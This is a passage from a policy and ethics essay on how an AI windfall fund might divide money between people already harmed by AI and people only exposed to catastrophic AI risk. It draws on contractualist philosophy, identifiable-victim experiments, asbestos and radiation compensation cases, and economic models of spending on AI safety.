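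For Voorhoeve, a claim is "strong enough" to count against another person's if its holder could fairly refuse to give it up for that person's sake. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against a death. Curran adds the case of a man who sees a child choking across a road. He must cross to help her, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him, so Curran concludes that a tiny risk of death doesn't count against a nearly certain death.

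The same test gives a different result for the man and the girl. A stranger may surely refuse to run a 1 percent risk of death to save someone else $20,000, so the girl's claim counts against the man's. Most people would also say that a stranger may refuse to give up $20,000 to spare someone else a 1 percent risk of death, so the man's claim counts against the girl's. Since both claims count, the group with the larger total claim takes priority, and eight billion exposed people would outweigh any likely number of fraud victims. If the chance of catastrophe were one in two million, however, the girl's claim might no longer count. A 40-mile drive carries about that risk of death, and a person arguably should make the drive if it would save a stranger $20,000. Nobody knows which of these probabilities is closer to the actual risk from AI.

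Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that small risks of death always count against a certain death, even when the risk is shared. In outline:

1. Suppose a lottery will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers at random, and a rescuer can either stop it or save one named Californian from certain death. The rescuer should stop the lottery.
2. Each New Yorker faces only a 1 in 10,000 risk, so risks that small must count against a certain death.
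3. Each claim belongs to one person, so its strength cannot depend on what else would happen to other people.
4. The New Yorkers' claims therefore count just as much when all eight million would live or die together.

Francis concludes that a rescuer should remove a shared 1 in 10,000 risk to eight million New Yorkers rather than save 100 Texans from certain death. Curran would presumably reject the third step of Francis's argument, since she thinks it matters whether the rescuer can expect to save anybody. But Francis's view is stronger if the aim is to respect people one at a time, because on Curran's view a New Yorker's claim can lose its force merely because her neighbours share her fate. The drawback of Francis's view is that people facing certain death may go unsaved so that the rescuer can remove a danger that would probably never have arrived.

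Some critics think the effort to limit adding up harms across people is hopeless. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried argues that many contractualist principles turn out to add up harms themselves, and that the rest would forbid nearly everything people do if applied to ordinary risks.

All these cases are about which danger to remove, but the fund would hand out money. Curran measures a person's complaint by the difference a policy makes to her well-being, and this changes whose claim comes first. In the Windfall Clause's worked example, an equal share for everyone came to about $60. If the fund spent everything on equal shares, the man would get $60 and remain almost $20,000 short. If it paid the harmed first and then ran out, the girl would go without $60. A contractualist would therefore pay the man, however many people went without $60.

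Voorhoeve's rule could lead to the same result, since a comfortably off person should probably give up $60 to save a stranger $20,000, but a family short of food might fairly refuse. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an online essay (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation), argues that contractualism generally favours very poor people alive today over future people, even when protecting future people has the higher expected value. The best reason to pay the girl before the man would then be that her family needs the money. That is a reason for aid, and it would apply equally if AI were perfectly safe.

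### Known and unknown victims

People may also favour the man because he is a particular person with a name and a story. Economists and psychologists have studied this preference since the 1960s, and the best-known experiments suggested it is strong.

In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) gave each of 76 students $10 and then took the money back from half of them by drawing cards. Each student who kept the $10 could share it with one who had lost it. Those who drew the loser's number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterward gave $2.12. Neither group learned anything else about the loser. In a second experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh could help house a needy family by donating some of the $5 they had just earned. They gave $2.93 if the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it had not.

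These experiments don't compare harmed people with people at risk. All the losing students had already lost their money, and all the families were already in need. The experiments varied only whether the recipient of the help had already been chosen.

In a later paper, *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) told subjects that people tend to give more to identifiable victims than to statistical ones. The subjects then gave less to identifiable victims and no more to statistical ones.

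More recent evidence for the effect is much weaker. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the 2007 work and found no effect. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, gives the share of variation explained as .000 (95 percent confidence interval .000 to .003). Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated another well-known experiment with 2,003 Americans. FORRT lists that replication as failed too, because people were no more willing to give to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

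Neither replication repeated the 2003 design, so that result may hold. But its samples were small, and the general preference for named victims now looks slight at best. Even a strong preference would be poor evidence of whom the fund should pay.

Some philosophers think known victims deserve priority regardless of how donors feel. In another of Frick's cases, a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on safety work that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent for each of 100 others. The safety work would save two lives in expectation, but Frick would rescue the trapped miner because no other miner has as much at stake. If the safety work covered 1,000 others and would save 20 lives in expectation, he thinks rescuing the one miner would go too far, and he lets the general good override the individual claims.

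Stefánsson reaches a similar view by extending Parfit's idea from welfare to chances of survival. He thinks an extra percentage point of survival usually matters more to someone who is likely to die than to someone who is likely to live. So taking one miner from no chance to near certainty is worth more than giving one extra point each to 100 miners who are already fairly safe. If he is right, the last percentage point of the girl's safety counts for less than the first point would for someone close to death. But he also suggests that the value of an extra point may rise again when a person is very close to certain survival, which could include her.

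Rüger thinks it makes no moral difference whether anyone can identify the victim. He imagines 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. A villain will either shoot at the ordinary box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25 and leave those hostages slightly disfigured, with a welfare of 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see who is in the ordinary box, a contractualist must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. Each hostage's expected welfare is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's approach would therefore let the person in the ordinary box die, even though only the glass has changed. Rüger mentions an argument by the philosopher Casper Hare that identification does matter, but finds it unconvincing.

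Michael Otsuka also gives unknown victims full weight, pointing out that an unknown victim is a real person whom others merely cannot name. Steuwer agrees if the victim's fate is already settled, as when a toxic dust will kill the one Californian with a certain gene. But if a random wheel has yet to pick the victim, Steuwer thinks that many people each have a claim against a small risk and nobody has a claim against certain death.

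This dispute matters less to the girl than it first appears, because a shared catastrophe would have no unknown victims. If it killed everyone, it would kill her, so she can already be named as a victim, though nobody knows whether it will happen. Some of the people already harmed cannot be named. Of the 419 graduates whom the company turned away, 19 lost a job to AI and will never find out. Otsuka and Steuwer would both give those 19 claims at full strength, because their loss has already happened. An approach based only on what is known about each applicant would give all 419 the same small claim, much like the girl's.

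## How have courts and compensation funds ranked the injured and the exposed?

For about forty years, mostly because of asbestos, courts and compensation funds have had to choose between people who are already ill and people who may become ill. Builders and shipyards widely used this mineral fibre as insulation. A worker who breathed the dust could feel well for decades and then develop mesothelioma, a nearly always fatal cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Others got lung cancer or asbestosis, lung scarring that ranges from mild to deadly. Most people who breathed the dust never became ill, but nobody could predict who would. Many of the companies responsible could not pay everyone who might one day sue.

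### Money now or a fund that lasts

In January 1993, twenty former asbestos manufacturers tried to settle nearly all future claims against them at once. The settlement covered people who had breathed the companies' asbestos at work, or through a family member's work, and had not yet sued. Anyone who did not opt out within three months would have almost no chance of suing later.

People with mesothelioma would usually get between $20,000 and $200,000. Exposure-only claimants, who were not yet ill or injured, would get nothing for their fear, their higher risk of cancer or the cost of medical check-ups. If they later fell ill, they could claim on the same scale as everyone else, and the companies promised not to argue that they had claimed too late.

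In *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an asbestos settlement in which nine people, some injured and some only exposed, had represented the whole group. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the injured mainly wanted "generous immediate payments", while people who had only been exposed needed a large fund protected from inflation. The settlement made no adjustment for inflation. At 3 percent inflation, a $200,000 payment to someone who fell ill after 30 years would have been worth about $82,000 in 1993 dollars.

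The lawyers who negotiated for future claimants also had divided loyalties, because they represented thousands of clients with lawsuits already under way. The companies resisted settling those lawsuits without some protection against later ones. In one of the side deals that followed, they promised more than $200 million to existing clients.

Casimir Balonis breathed asbestos in the late 1940s. Doctors diagnosed his mesothelioma in May 1994, after the opt-out deadline. When he and his wife sued in Maryland, they faced a contempt charge for violating the federal judge's ban on separate lawsuits. He died eight months before the Supreme Court ruled.

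Justice Stephen Breyer, in a partial dissent in *Amchem*, thought the majority had underestimated how badly people harmed by or exposed to asbestos needed a settlement. Between 13 and 21 million Americans had encountered it at work, and the lower court had found that the sickest often waited years while money went to people with mild disease and no impairment. Breyer added that conflicts among claimants arise whenever one company injures several people, since each payment leaves less for the others. He thought the deal might help people who became ill later, because they would no longer have to sue early to avoid missing a deadline.

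The majority decided that the injured and the exposed needed separate representatives, without deciding which group should be paid first. A windfall fund could follow the same rule easily enough by giving the laid-off woman and the girl in Azerbaijan different people to argue for them.

But the case gives the girl less support than it may seem to. The objectors did complain that healthy people would get nothing for check-ups, but the Court was worried about having money left for those who later fell ill. In McCarthy's terms, the exposed wanted a guarantee that would still be good when they needed it. The main conflict was between people already ill and people who would become ill later.

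### When is a fund really limited?

Two years later the Court considered a settlement by Fibreboard, another asbestos company, in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp.* (1999). The settlement was worth $1.535 billion, nearly all of it from insurers, and this time nobody could opt out. The argument for making it mandatory was that the money was limited, so people who sued separately could use it up before others were paid anything.

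The Court agreed that a limited fund can justify a compulsory settlement, but it took the conditions from older cases. In those cases the fund had a definite limit and could not cover all the claims. The whole fund went to the claimants, who each received the same percentage of what they were owed.

Fibreboard's settlement fell short of this model. The lower courts had accepted the negotiators' figure for the insurance money without checking whether more was available. Fibreboard was worth about $235 million but contributed only $500,000 of its own money. The lawyers had also settled 45,000 existing cases separately, with half the money payable immediately.

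An appeals court saw no conflict between the injured and the exposed because the settlement gave neither group better terms. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, saying that treating them all the same "is itself an allocation decision", and almost certainly not the one the injured would have chosen. An equal dividend from a windfall fund is also an allocation decision, because sending everyone $60 gives the man in Ohio no priority for his $20,000 loss.

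*Ortiz* also bears on the Windfall Clause. In the clause's worked example, the company pays $488 billion and keeps about $4.5 trillion, so only the company's promise limits the fund. The Court's conditions would not prevent a voluntary pledge, because they apply to settlements that take away people's right to sue. But if the company owed damages to people it had injured, it could hardly use the size of its own pledge to justify paying them only in part.

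### The Manville Trust

Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos producer, went bankrupt in 1982 facing thousands of lawsuits. In 1988, a trust took over its debts to asbestos victims, with about $2.2 billion and a plan to pay every claim in full. The plan was based on a forecast of 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's whole life. More than 100,000 arrived in the first year, the trust's finance chief, Mark Lederer, told the Senate. The trust then cut its payments from 100 percent of a claim's value to 10 percent (Lederer 2005, *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*).

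Between 1990 and 1995, while lawyers argued over a new plan, the Manville trust paid only people in urgent medical or financial need, ranking them ahead of others who also had claims to compensation. The chairman hoped to raise the 10 percent payment rate when the trust knew more about future claims, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, but the trust halved it in 2001. The rate is now 5.1 percent and last changed in February 2021, according to *Johns-Manville*, a page on a law-firm-backed information site for patients.

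| Rules in force | Standard value of a mesothelioma claim | Percentage paid | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 rules | $200,000 | 10% | $20,000 |
| 1995 rules after the 2001 cut | $200,000 | 5% | $10,000 |
| 2002 rules | $350,000 | 5% | $17,500 |
| Since February 2021 | $350,000 | 5.1% | $17,850 |

The 2002 rules raised the standard value for mesothelioma, which made up for most of the cut, but people who filed late still received much less than people who filed early. In its first year the trust settled more than 12,600 claims for nearly $500 million, an average of about $40,000 across all illnesses. Someone dying of mesothelioma today gets less than half that average, before adjusting for inflation.

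Roughly 85 percent of the Americans who filed with the trust up to 2005 did not have cancer. The pattern was similar across the country. About 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002, and companies and insurers had spent $70 billion. Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005) found in a RAND study, *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, that non-cancer claims had driven the surge of the 1990s. Claims Journal's *Rand Study* (2005) reported that they made up 90 percent of new claims by the end of that period. An interim version of the RAND study, published in 2002, estimated that people without cancer had received about 65 percent of the compensation.

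Claimants without cancer could still be seriously ill, since severe asbestosis can kill. The American Academy of Actuaries (2006) wrote only that "some evidence suggests" that most of them were not impaired at the time. Payments to these claimants also can't account for all the missing money. Only about 42 cents of each dollar spent on asbestos litigation reached any claimant, according to Claims Journal's account of the RAND figures, and the rest went to lawyers and other costs. The Manville Trust would still have run short of money if it had set its first payments for 100,000 claims and received 200,000 from people with cancer.

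The number of claims depended heavily on whether people who were barely affected filed. In 1983 the epidemiologist Alexander Walker predicted about 45,000 claims by 2009, but warned that the number could pass 600,000 if people with only slight changes on an X-ray filed too. By 2005 the trust had received about 573,000 non-cancer claims. Lederer observed that cancer claims follow the biology of the disease, while non-cancer claims depend much more on the law, the economy and the trust's own payment rules. If a fund paid people for being slightly affected or frightened, the number of claims would probably also depend partly on what it offered.

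### Criteria, registers and reserves

Trusts and courts responded first with stricter medical criteria. Under its 1995 rules, the Manville Trust valued a lung cancer claim at $60,000 even without evidence of underlying asbestos disease, if the person had worked amid visible asbestos dust for 15 years. Under the 2002 rules, staff had to review each such claim individually and could value it at no more than $50,000. Claimants received only 5 or 10 percent of these sums, depending on when they filed. Non-cancer filings fell sharply once the new rules were fully in force. Lederer thought the rules alone could explain the drop, but investigations of the firms that screened workers for lung changes, and a bill then before Congress, may also have contributed.

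Stricter criteria that exclude unimpaired people may also exclude some who are dying, because it can be hard to prove that asbestos caused a person's lung cancer even when it did.

A deferred registry is a gentler method. Courts in Massachusetts, Chicago, Baltimore and later New York City let people with minor lung changes put their claims on an inactive list, where there is no trial or payment and the deadline for suing stops running. If a person on the list becomes seriously ill, her claim moves to the active list. Without a registry, a healthy worker whose X-ray shows slight changes may have to sue at once or lose the right to sue, and the company often finds it cheaper to pay him something than to fight the case. The registry preserves his claim while letting the company save its money for people who are ill. The *Amchem* settlement would have done much the same for people who had not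 yet fallen ill.

Small early payments can also do harm if they close the matter. Mealey's' *Ohio Bankruptcy Judge Says Review Of Surviving Son’s Trust Claim Precluded* (2026) reports on a man who accepted money from an asbestos trust in 2001 for a condition that was not cancer and later died of mesothelioma. His son asked a judge to order the trust to review a claim for the cancer, and in February 2026 the judge refused for the second time. (How a fund should deduct earlier payments is a separate matter from whether it should treat them as final.)

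Reserves are the most direct protection for people who will fall ill later. Since 1994, American bankruptcy law has let asbestos companies move their debts to a trust if a judge appoints someone to represent future claimants and the trust can treat present and future claims of the same kind in much the same way. Suppose a trust has $1 billion and 10,000 ill people, each owed $100,000. It could pay them all in full today. If it expects another 10,000 such claims, it should pay 50 percent, and if it expects another 90,000, only 10 percent. (This ignores the interest that the reserve would earn.)

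How much a trust can pay each person depends on its forecast of future claims. In 2001 the Manville Trust's consultants gave it eight projections, ranging from 748,000 to almost 2.7 million future claims. A forecast that is too low leaves too little money for people who fall ill later, while one that is too high means people die having received less than the trust could have paid them.

Congress considered replacing asbestos lawsuits with a national fund. Under a 2005 bill, companies and insurers would have paid $140 billion into the fund, and claimants would have qualified without proving fault. According to the U.S. Senate's 2005 report on the bill, eligible claimants would have received either money or medical monitoring, meaning regular check-ups to catch disease early. The monitoring was for exposed workers who were not impaired. The bill never became law. It reached the Senate floor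 in February 2006 but ran into an objection under the budget rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Asbestos Litigation*.

### Fear, check-ups and bare risk in American courts

Some exposed people sued before they became ill. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, removed insulation from pipes under Grand Central Terminal in New York. He and his colleagues were so covered in dust that people called them the snowmen of Grand Central. His experts put his added risk of death from asbestos disease at between 1 and 5 percent. He sued the railway over his fear of cancer and for the cost of yearly check-ups.

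In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court denied Buckley damages for his fear because he had no symptoms, and also refused him a lump sum for check-ups. Breyer, writing for the majority this time, noted that tens of millions of people might have had contact with some dangerous substance, and that a flood of their claims could use up money that more seriously harmed people needed. The ruling put the injured first about as clearly as any court has. Buckley's added risk of death was at least as high as the 1 percent that the girl in Azerbaijan faces in the earlier examples, and it was far better documented.

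Two justices would have let him recover the cost of the check-ups. Some state courts, including those of New Jersey and Massachusetts, do make companies pay for check-ups of people who are not ill. The argument for this is strong where early treatment helps, because the check-up is then a real and sensible expense caused by the exposure.

The rule on fear changes once a person is already ill. In *Norfolk & Western v. Ayers* (2003), six former railway workers with asbestosis sought damages that included their fear of getting cancer. The Court allowed this by five votes to four, provided they could prove that the fear was genuine and serious. Requiring an existing illness helps show that the fear has some basis and limits the number of claimants, though a healthy person may be just as afraid. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that money paid for the fear of cancer might not be available to people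 who got it.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is closer to AI, because the mistake came from software. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, without checking dates of birth or anything else. A California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report said he might be on the list. TransUnion had put similar warnings in the files of 8,184 other people.

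The Court let only 1,853 of these people, including Ramirez, claim damages for the warnings, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false warning in their files, but nobody had asked for their reports in the period covered by the case. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, who would normally have no grounds to sue. Under the ruling, a person facing a serious and imminent risk may still ask a federal court to stop it, but cannot claim damages for the risk alone.

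This limits what federal courts can do, but Congress could still set up a fund that pays exposed people, just as it can send money to anyone else.

### Two English cases

From the 1980s, British employers and their insurers paid people with pleural plaques, which are small patches of thickened tissue around the lungs. Plaques show that a person has inhaled asbestos, but they rarely cause symptoms and do not turn into cancer. A typical final settlement was between £12,500 and £20,000. In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ended these payments. The judges held that harmless plaques, the risk of future illness and anxiety about that illness did not individually count as damage in law. They also rejected the claimants' argument that the three together should be enough.

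Politicians were less willing to leave these men with nothing. The Scottish Parliament restored the right to sue in Scotland in 2009, and the British government gave £5,000 each to people in England and Wales who had started a claim before the ruling. People there who had not yet started a claim could not sue and did not qualify for the payment.

In *Barker v Corus* (2006), a majority of the same court had held that employers who exposed a man to asbestos should each pay only in proportion to the risk they had created. Mr Barker died of mesothelioma after breathing asbestos while working for two employers and while self-employed. No doctor could say which period had caused the disease, but the court had already relaxed the usual rules of proof for such cases. Lord Hoffmann explained the decision by treating the damage as the risk of getting the disease instead of the disease itself, which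 sounds much more favourable to people who have only been exposed.

Hoffmann's rule in that case applied only to people who had developed the disease, so a healthy person with the same exposure still got nothing. Treating risk as the damage also made the victims worse off, because each employer owed only its share. An employer that had created 30 percent of the risk owed £30,000 of a £100,000 claim, and if the other employers had gone out of business, the widow lost the remaining £70,000. Within three months Parliament changed the law for mesothelioma, so that any responsible employer could again be made to pay in full. MPs were mostly concerned about widows being left short of money, and the philosophical argument over whether risk is a harm had little to do with the change.

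### Exposure as evidence

A compensation fund can require exposure for eligibility but pay only people who became ill. The US Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 covered people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests, taken part in the tests, or mined uranium. Because nobody can prove that fallout caused a particular cancer, Congress did not require claimants to prove it. "Downwinders" qualified if they had been in a listed area for a minimum time during a specified period and later developed one of the listed cancers, while those who stayed healthy got nothing.

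The scheme stopped taking claims in June 2024, and Congress revived it in July 2025. The new law raised the payment for downwinders from $50,000 to $100,000, covered more places, and opened the scheme to people who had lived near waste from the wartime atomic bomb project. By mid-February 2026 the government had approved 1,755 claims under the new law, worth about $124 million, and another 10,683 were pending, according to the Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 02/18/2026* (2026). It had refused no claims under the new law, whereas under the old rules it had refused about one downwinder in six.

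Many of these people would have got cancer anyway, so the fund pays some people the tests did not harm. Congress accepted this because the alternative was to turn away everyone the tests had harmed.

The American fund for victims of the September 11 attacks (VCF) asks for similar proof. In a 2026 report, the fund describes a claim as premature if the claimant has no certified physical condition, and as insufficient if she has not proved she was there. It counted 70 premature claims in 2024 and two in 2025. A separate health programme offers rescue and clean-up workers regular check-ups even if they feel well, so people who were exposed get medical care and those who are ill can also get money.

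### Payments to people who were not ill

The clearest case of paying the exposed comes from Fernald, Ohio, where a government contractor processed uranium for nuclear weapons and released some of it into the air and water. Neighbours sued in 1985, and in 1989 the US Department of Energy agreed to settle for $78 million. The money covered distress, lost property value and medical monitoring. People had to show that they had lived or worked near the plant, but they did not have to be ill. Nearly 10,000 joined the monitoring programme, which gave them free examinations until 2008.

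Even this mostly compensated people for ordinary losses, such as sleepless nights and houses that nobody wanted to buy, rather than for risk itself. The free examinations came closest to a benefit for exposure alone, but they were a service, not money that people could spend on something else. The federal government was also paying, so the neighbours were not taking money from a fund that others needed.

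In the mid-2000s, people who had drunk water contaminated with a chemical from a DuPont plant in West Virginia agreed with the company that a panel of scientists would work out which diseases the chemical probably caused. The panel used data from about 69,000 of them, who answered a health questionnaire and gave blood for up to $400 each. People with a disease the panel linked to the chemical could sue, and DuPont would not dispute that the chemical could cause it. The panel found links to six conditions, and in 2017 DuPont and a related company settled about 3,550 lawsuits for $671 million, an average of nearly $190,000 each.

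The residents received the $400 for helping to find out who had been harmed, not for having been exposed. The payments totaled about $28 million, a small fraction of what the ill received later. An AI fund could likewise buy employment records from workers in occupations where job losses are hard to trace, then use the records to decide which later claims to presume valid.

### Where AI differs from asbestos

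When an asbestos trust holds money back for exposed people, some of them are certain to fall ill and need it, although the forecasts have often been bad. A reserve for people exposed to extinction would never pay anyone, because either the catastrophe doesn't happen and there are no victims, or it does and nobody is left to claim. Meanwhile, the man in Ohio would be waiting for his $20,000. The best argument the asbestos cases offer the exposed, that money should be kept back for them, therefore fails for the risk that most worries Bostrom and colleagues.

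A reserve works better for a smaller catastrophe. If someone used AI to start an epidemic that killed five million people, a reserve could help the survivors and bereaved families. But several of the 2026 proposals would hold the reserve in AI companies' shares, which might be worth very little when the claims arrived.

Future victims of ordinary AI harms most closely resemble the later asbestos claimants. They will include people who lose their savings in 2040 to a scam that uses a fake voice, and workers whose jobs disappear after the fund opens. If the fund spent everything on the first people to apply, it would repeat the Manville Trust's first year.

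Medical monitoring has no obvious equivalent for the girl in Azerbaijan either. An X-ray can detect damage in a pipefitter's lungs, but no examination of the girl would show whether an AI catastrophe was coming. Requiring proof of exposure would not limit who could claim, because everyone alive is exposed to the risk of extinction, while only some Americans lived downwind of the nuclear tests.

A fund for lost jobs could still use proof of exposure instead of certifying whole workplaces. It might pay anyone who had worked in a call centre for two years and lost the job after a certain date, without asking what caused the dismissal.

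## Would safety spending serve the exposed better than cash?

A lower chance of catastrophe would protect the girl in Azerbaijan, but a check-up would not. She couldn't buy that lower chance with a $60 payment, because nobody can sell protection from extinction to one person at a time. Eight billion people would first have to pool their $60 payments, whereas a windfall fund already holds the money in one place.

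Medical monitoring, such as the free examinations at Fernald, is a precedent for giving exposed people a service instead of cash. But it is unclear how much safety the money would buy, and whether safety can settle a claim at all.

### What prevention is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, puts the value of a statistical life at $10 million for Americans. A person should then be willing to pay 1 percent of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. This is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the $100,000 protects all the years she has left, so she could spread the cost over 20 years, at $5,000 a year.

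Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to limit a disease that killed around 0.3 percent of people. He grants that 4 percent may not have been the right amount.

The $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, and real spending might remove very little of it. Jones therefore looks for the point at which another dollar of prevention does as much good as another dollar of ordinary consumption. At that point,

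s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income that goes to prevention, and 1 − s is the share left to live on. δ is the risk of extinction, and η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Since $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, v is 180. With a risk of 1 percent and an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers a low guess, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

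In the baseline case of his full model, the world faces a single 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The table gives the best level of spending in this case and in four variations. Only the last variation includes future generations.

| Assumption | Best spending each year, as a share of output | Risk that remains |
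|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, for example, the best amount would fall to zero if the risk were 0.1 percent, or if spending were a fifth as effective.

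The baseline answer is hard to reconcile with the $100,000. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but it lowers the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures spending in ten-year blocks of income but the value of life in single years. With matching units, the first dollar of baseline spending would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount would be zero. The short formula needs the same correction, which changes 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent a year for ten years.

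The case for safety spending is stronger if the danger is greater. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the first dollar spent would buy about $2.10 worth of safety.

Current spending is also very low. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and puts 1 percent of American output at more than $310 billion a year. Even 0.18 percent would be about $56 billion. The world spent a little over $100 million on extinction risk from AI in 2024, according to an estimate in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column.

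None of this shows that anyone owes the girl money or safety. Jones asks what prevention is worth to the people it protects, and he notes that the same method would apply to an asteroid strike, where nobody would be at fault.

### Sixty dollars or a slightly safer world

Jones's assumptions allow a rough comparison with cash. Suppose the fund spent the whole $488 billion from the Windfall Clause's worked example, about 1.6 percent of a year's American output, on prevention. If the spending were as effective as in his baseline, it would lower the risk from 1 percent to about 0.9945 percent.

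For an American whose life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $545, nine times the $60 she would get in cash. If the value of life is scaled down to Azerbaijan's income, the reduction is worth about $55 for the girl, so her family might slightly prefer the $60. That scaling may be objectionable, but poor families do have urgent uses for cash.

Prevention looks better here than in the corrected version of Jones's model because the fund would protect eight billion people, whereas Jones has Americans pay and counts only American lives. On Jones's basis, the same $488 billion would buy about $185 billion worth of safety.

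The comparison depends almost entirely on a guess about how effective safety spending is, and nobody has data on that. If the spending were a tenth as effective as assumed, it would be worth about $55 to the American and $5.50 to the girl, and both would be better off with the cash.

The timing of the money also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and work on stronger models during an 18-month rush to systems that outperform top experts. In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent, or from 75 to 51 percent if the initial danger is greater. These figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. More generally, starting early helps because what researchers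 learn early reduces the danger at every later step.

A windfall fund, by contrast, would get most of its money after the rush had succeeded. Jones suggests funding safety research with a tax on the specialised chips that AI runs on. Such a tax could raise money before any windfall.

### Can safety settle a debt?

Suppose the girl does have a claim against AI developers for putting her at risk. Developers already owe people reasonable precautions, so taking them cannot compensate anyone for having been endangered, just as a man who has been speeding past a school does not make it up to the children by slowing down. If the fund paid for tests that a developer should have run, the developer would save money at the expense of everyone with a claim on the fund.

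This objection doesn't apply to protection that no developer has a duty to provide, such as better air filters in hospitals to slow an engineered epidemic. And developers may fail to provide even the safety they owe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build AI with general human-level abilities. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected payoff for them. If competition is that strong, the girl may be better off if the fund pays for the missing precautions and then tries to recover the cost from the companies. (Whether a company may subtract its safety spending from what it owes is a problem of double counting.)

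Prevention also does nothing about danger that has already passed. Safer systems in 2045 would not help the girl's grandmother, who died the year before. This matters little if exposure to risk is not itself a loss. But if the girl is a partner with a claim to part of the winnings, safety is a poor substitute for cash, because a partner owed a share of the profits would not accept a promise to run the business more carefully instead.

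A third worry is that safety spending could enrich the companies that created the risk, because a model that reliably does what people ask is both safer and easier to sell. Gan accepts that genuine safety research can make AI more capable, and that it is hard to tell apart from research meant to do so. If companies took the computing power for safety research from customers, some of the exposed people would get worse service in exchange for their own protection. Gan finds that customers lose less if the computing power comes from work on stronger AI models, provided that work uses a large enough share of the total (above 64 percent in one version of Gan's model). According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers.

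Safety work can protect the girl even if a company also profits from it, just as seat belts protect passengers even if they help sell cars. But a company that benefits should pay for at least part of the work, and should not alone choose what to study. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, called for much more public money for researchers outside the industry, partly because companies may cut their own safety research when markets change.

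Safety spending therefore addresses the girl's complaint that companies are still endangering her well, but it addresses her other possible claims badly or not at all. It would also protect the man in Ohio, who is exposed like everyone else, but he would still be $20,000 short.

### Does concern about catastrophe take money from present harms?

Critics argue that people already harmed by AI have lost out to worries about extinction. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

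Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more detailed case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, because no present injustice can compete with the result. They conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other". They also point to funding, including $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. And they argue that concern about extinction suits AI companies, which can fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding accountability for the harm they do now.

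The objection to the multiplication is sound, because a fund that gave full weight to trillions of future people would never pay the man in Ohio, however small the remaining risk. Jones avoids this problem by leaving future people out of his main results. He is more vulnerable to another of AlgorithmWatch's charges, false precision. Because there is no record from which to estimate the risk, his simulations draw it evenly from between 0 and 2 percent, and the optimal spending then ranges from nothing to a large share of the economy.

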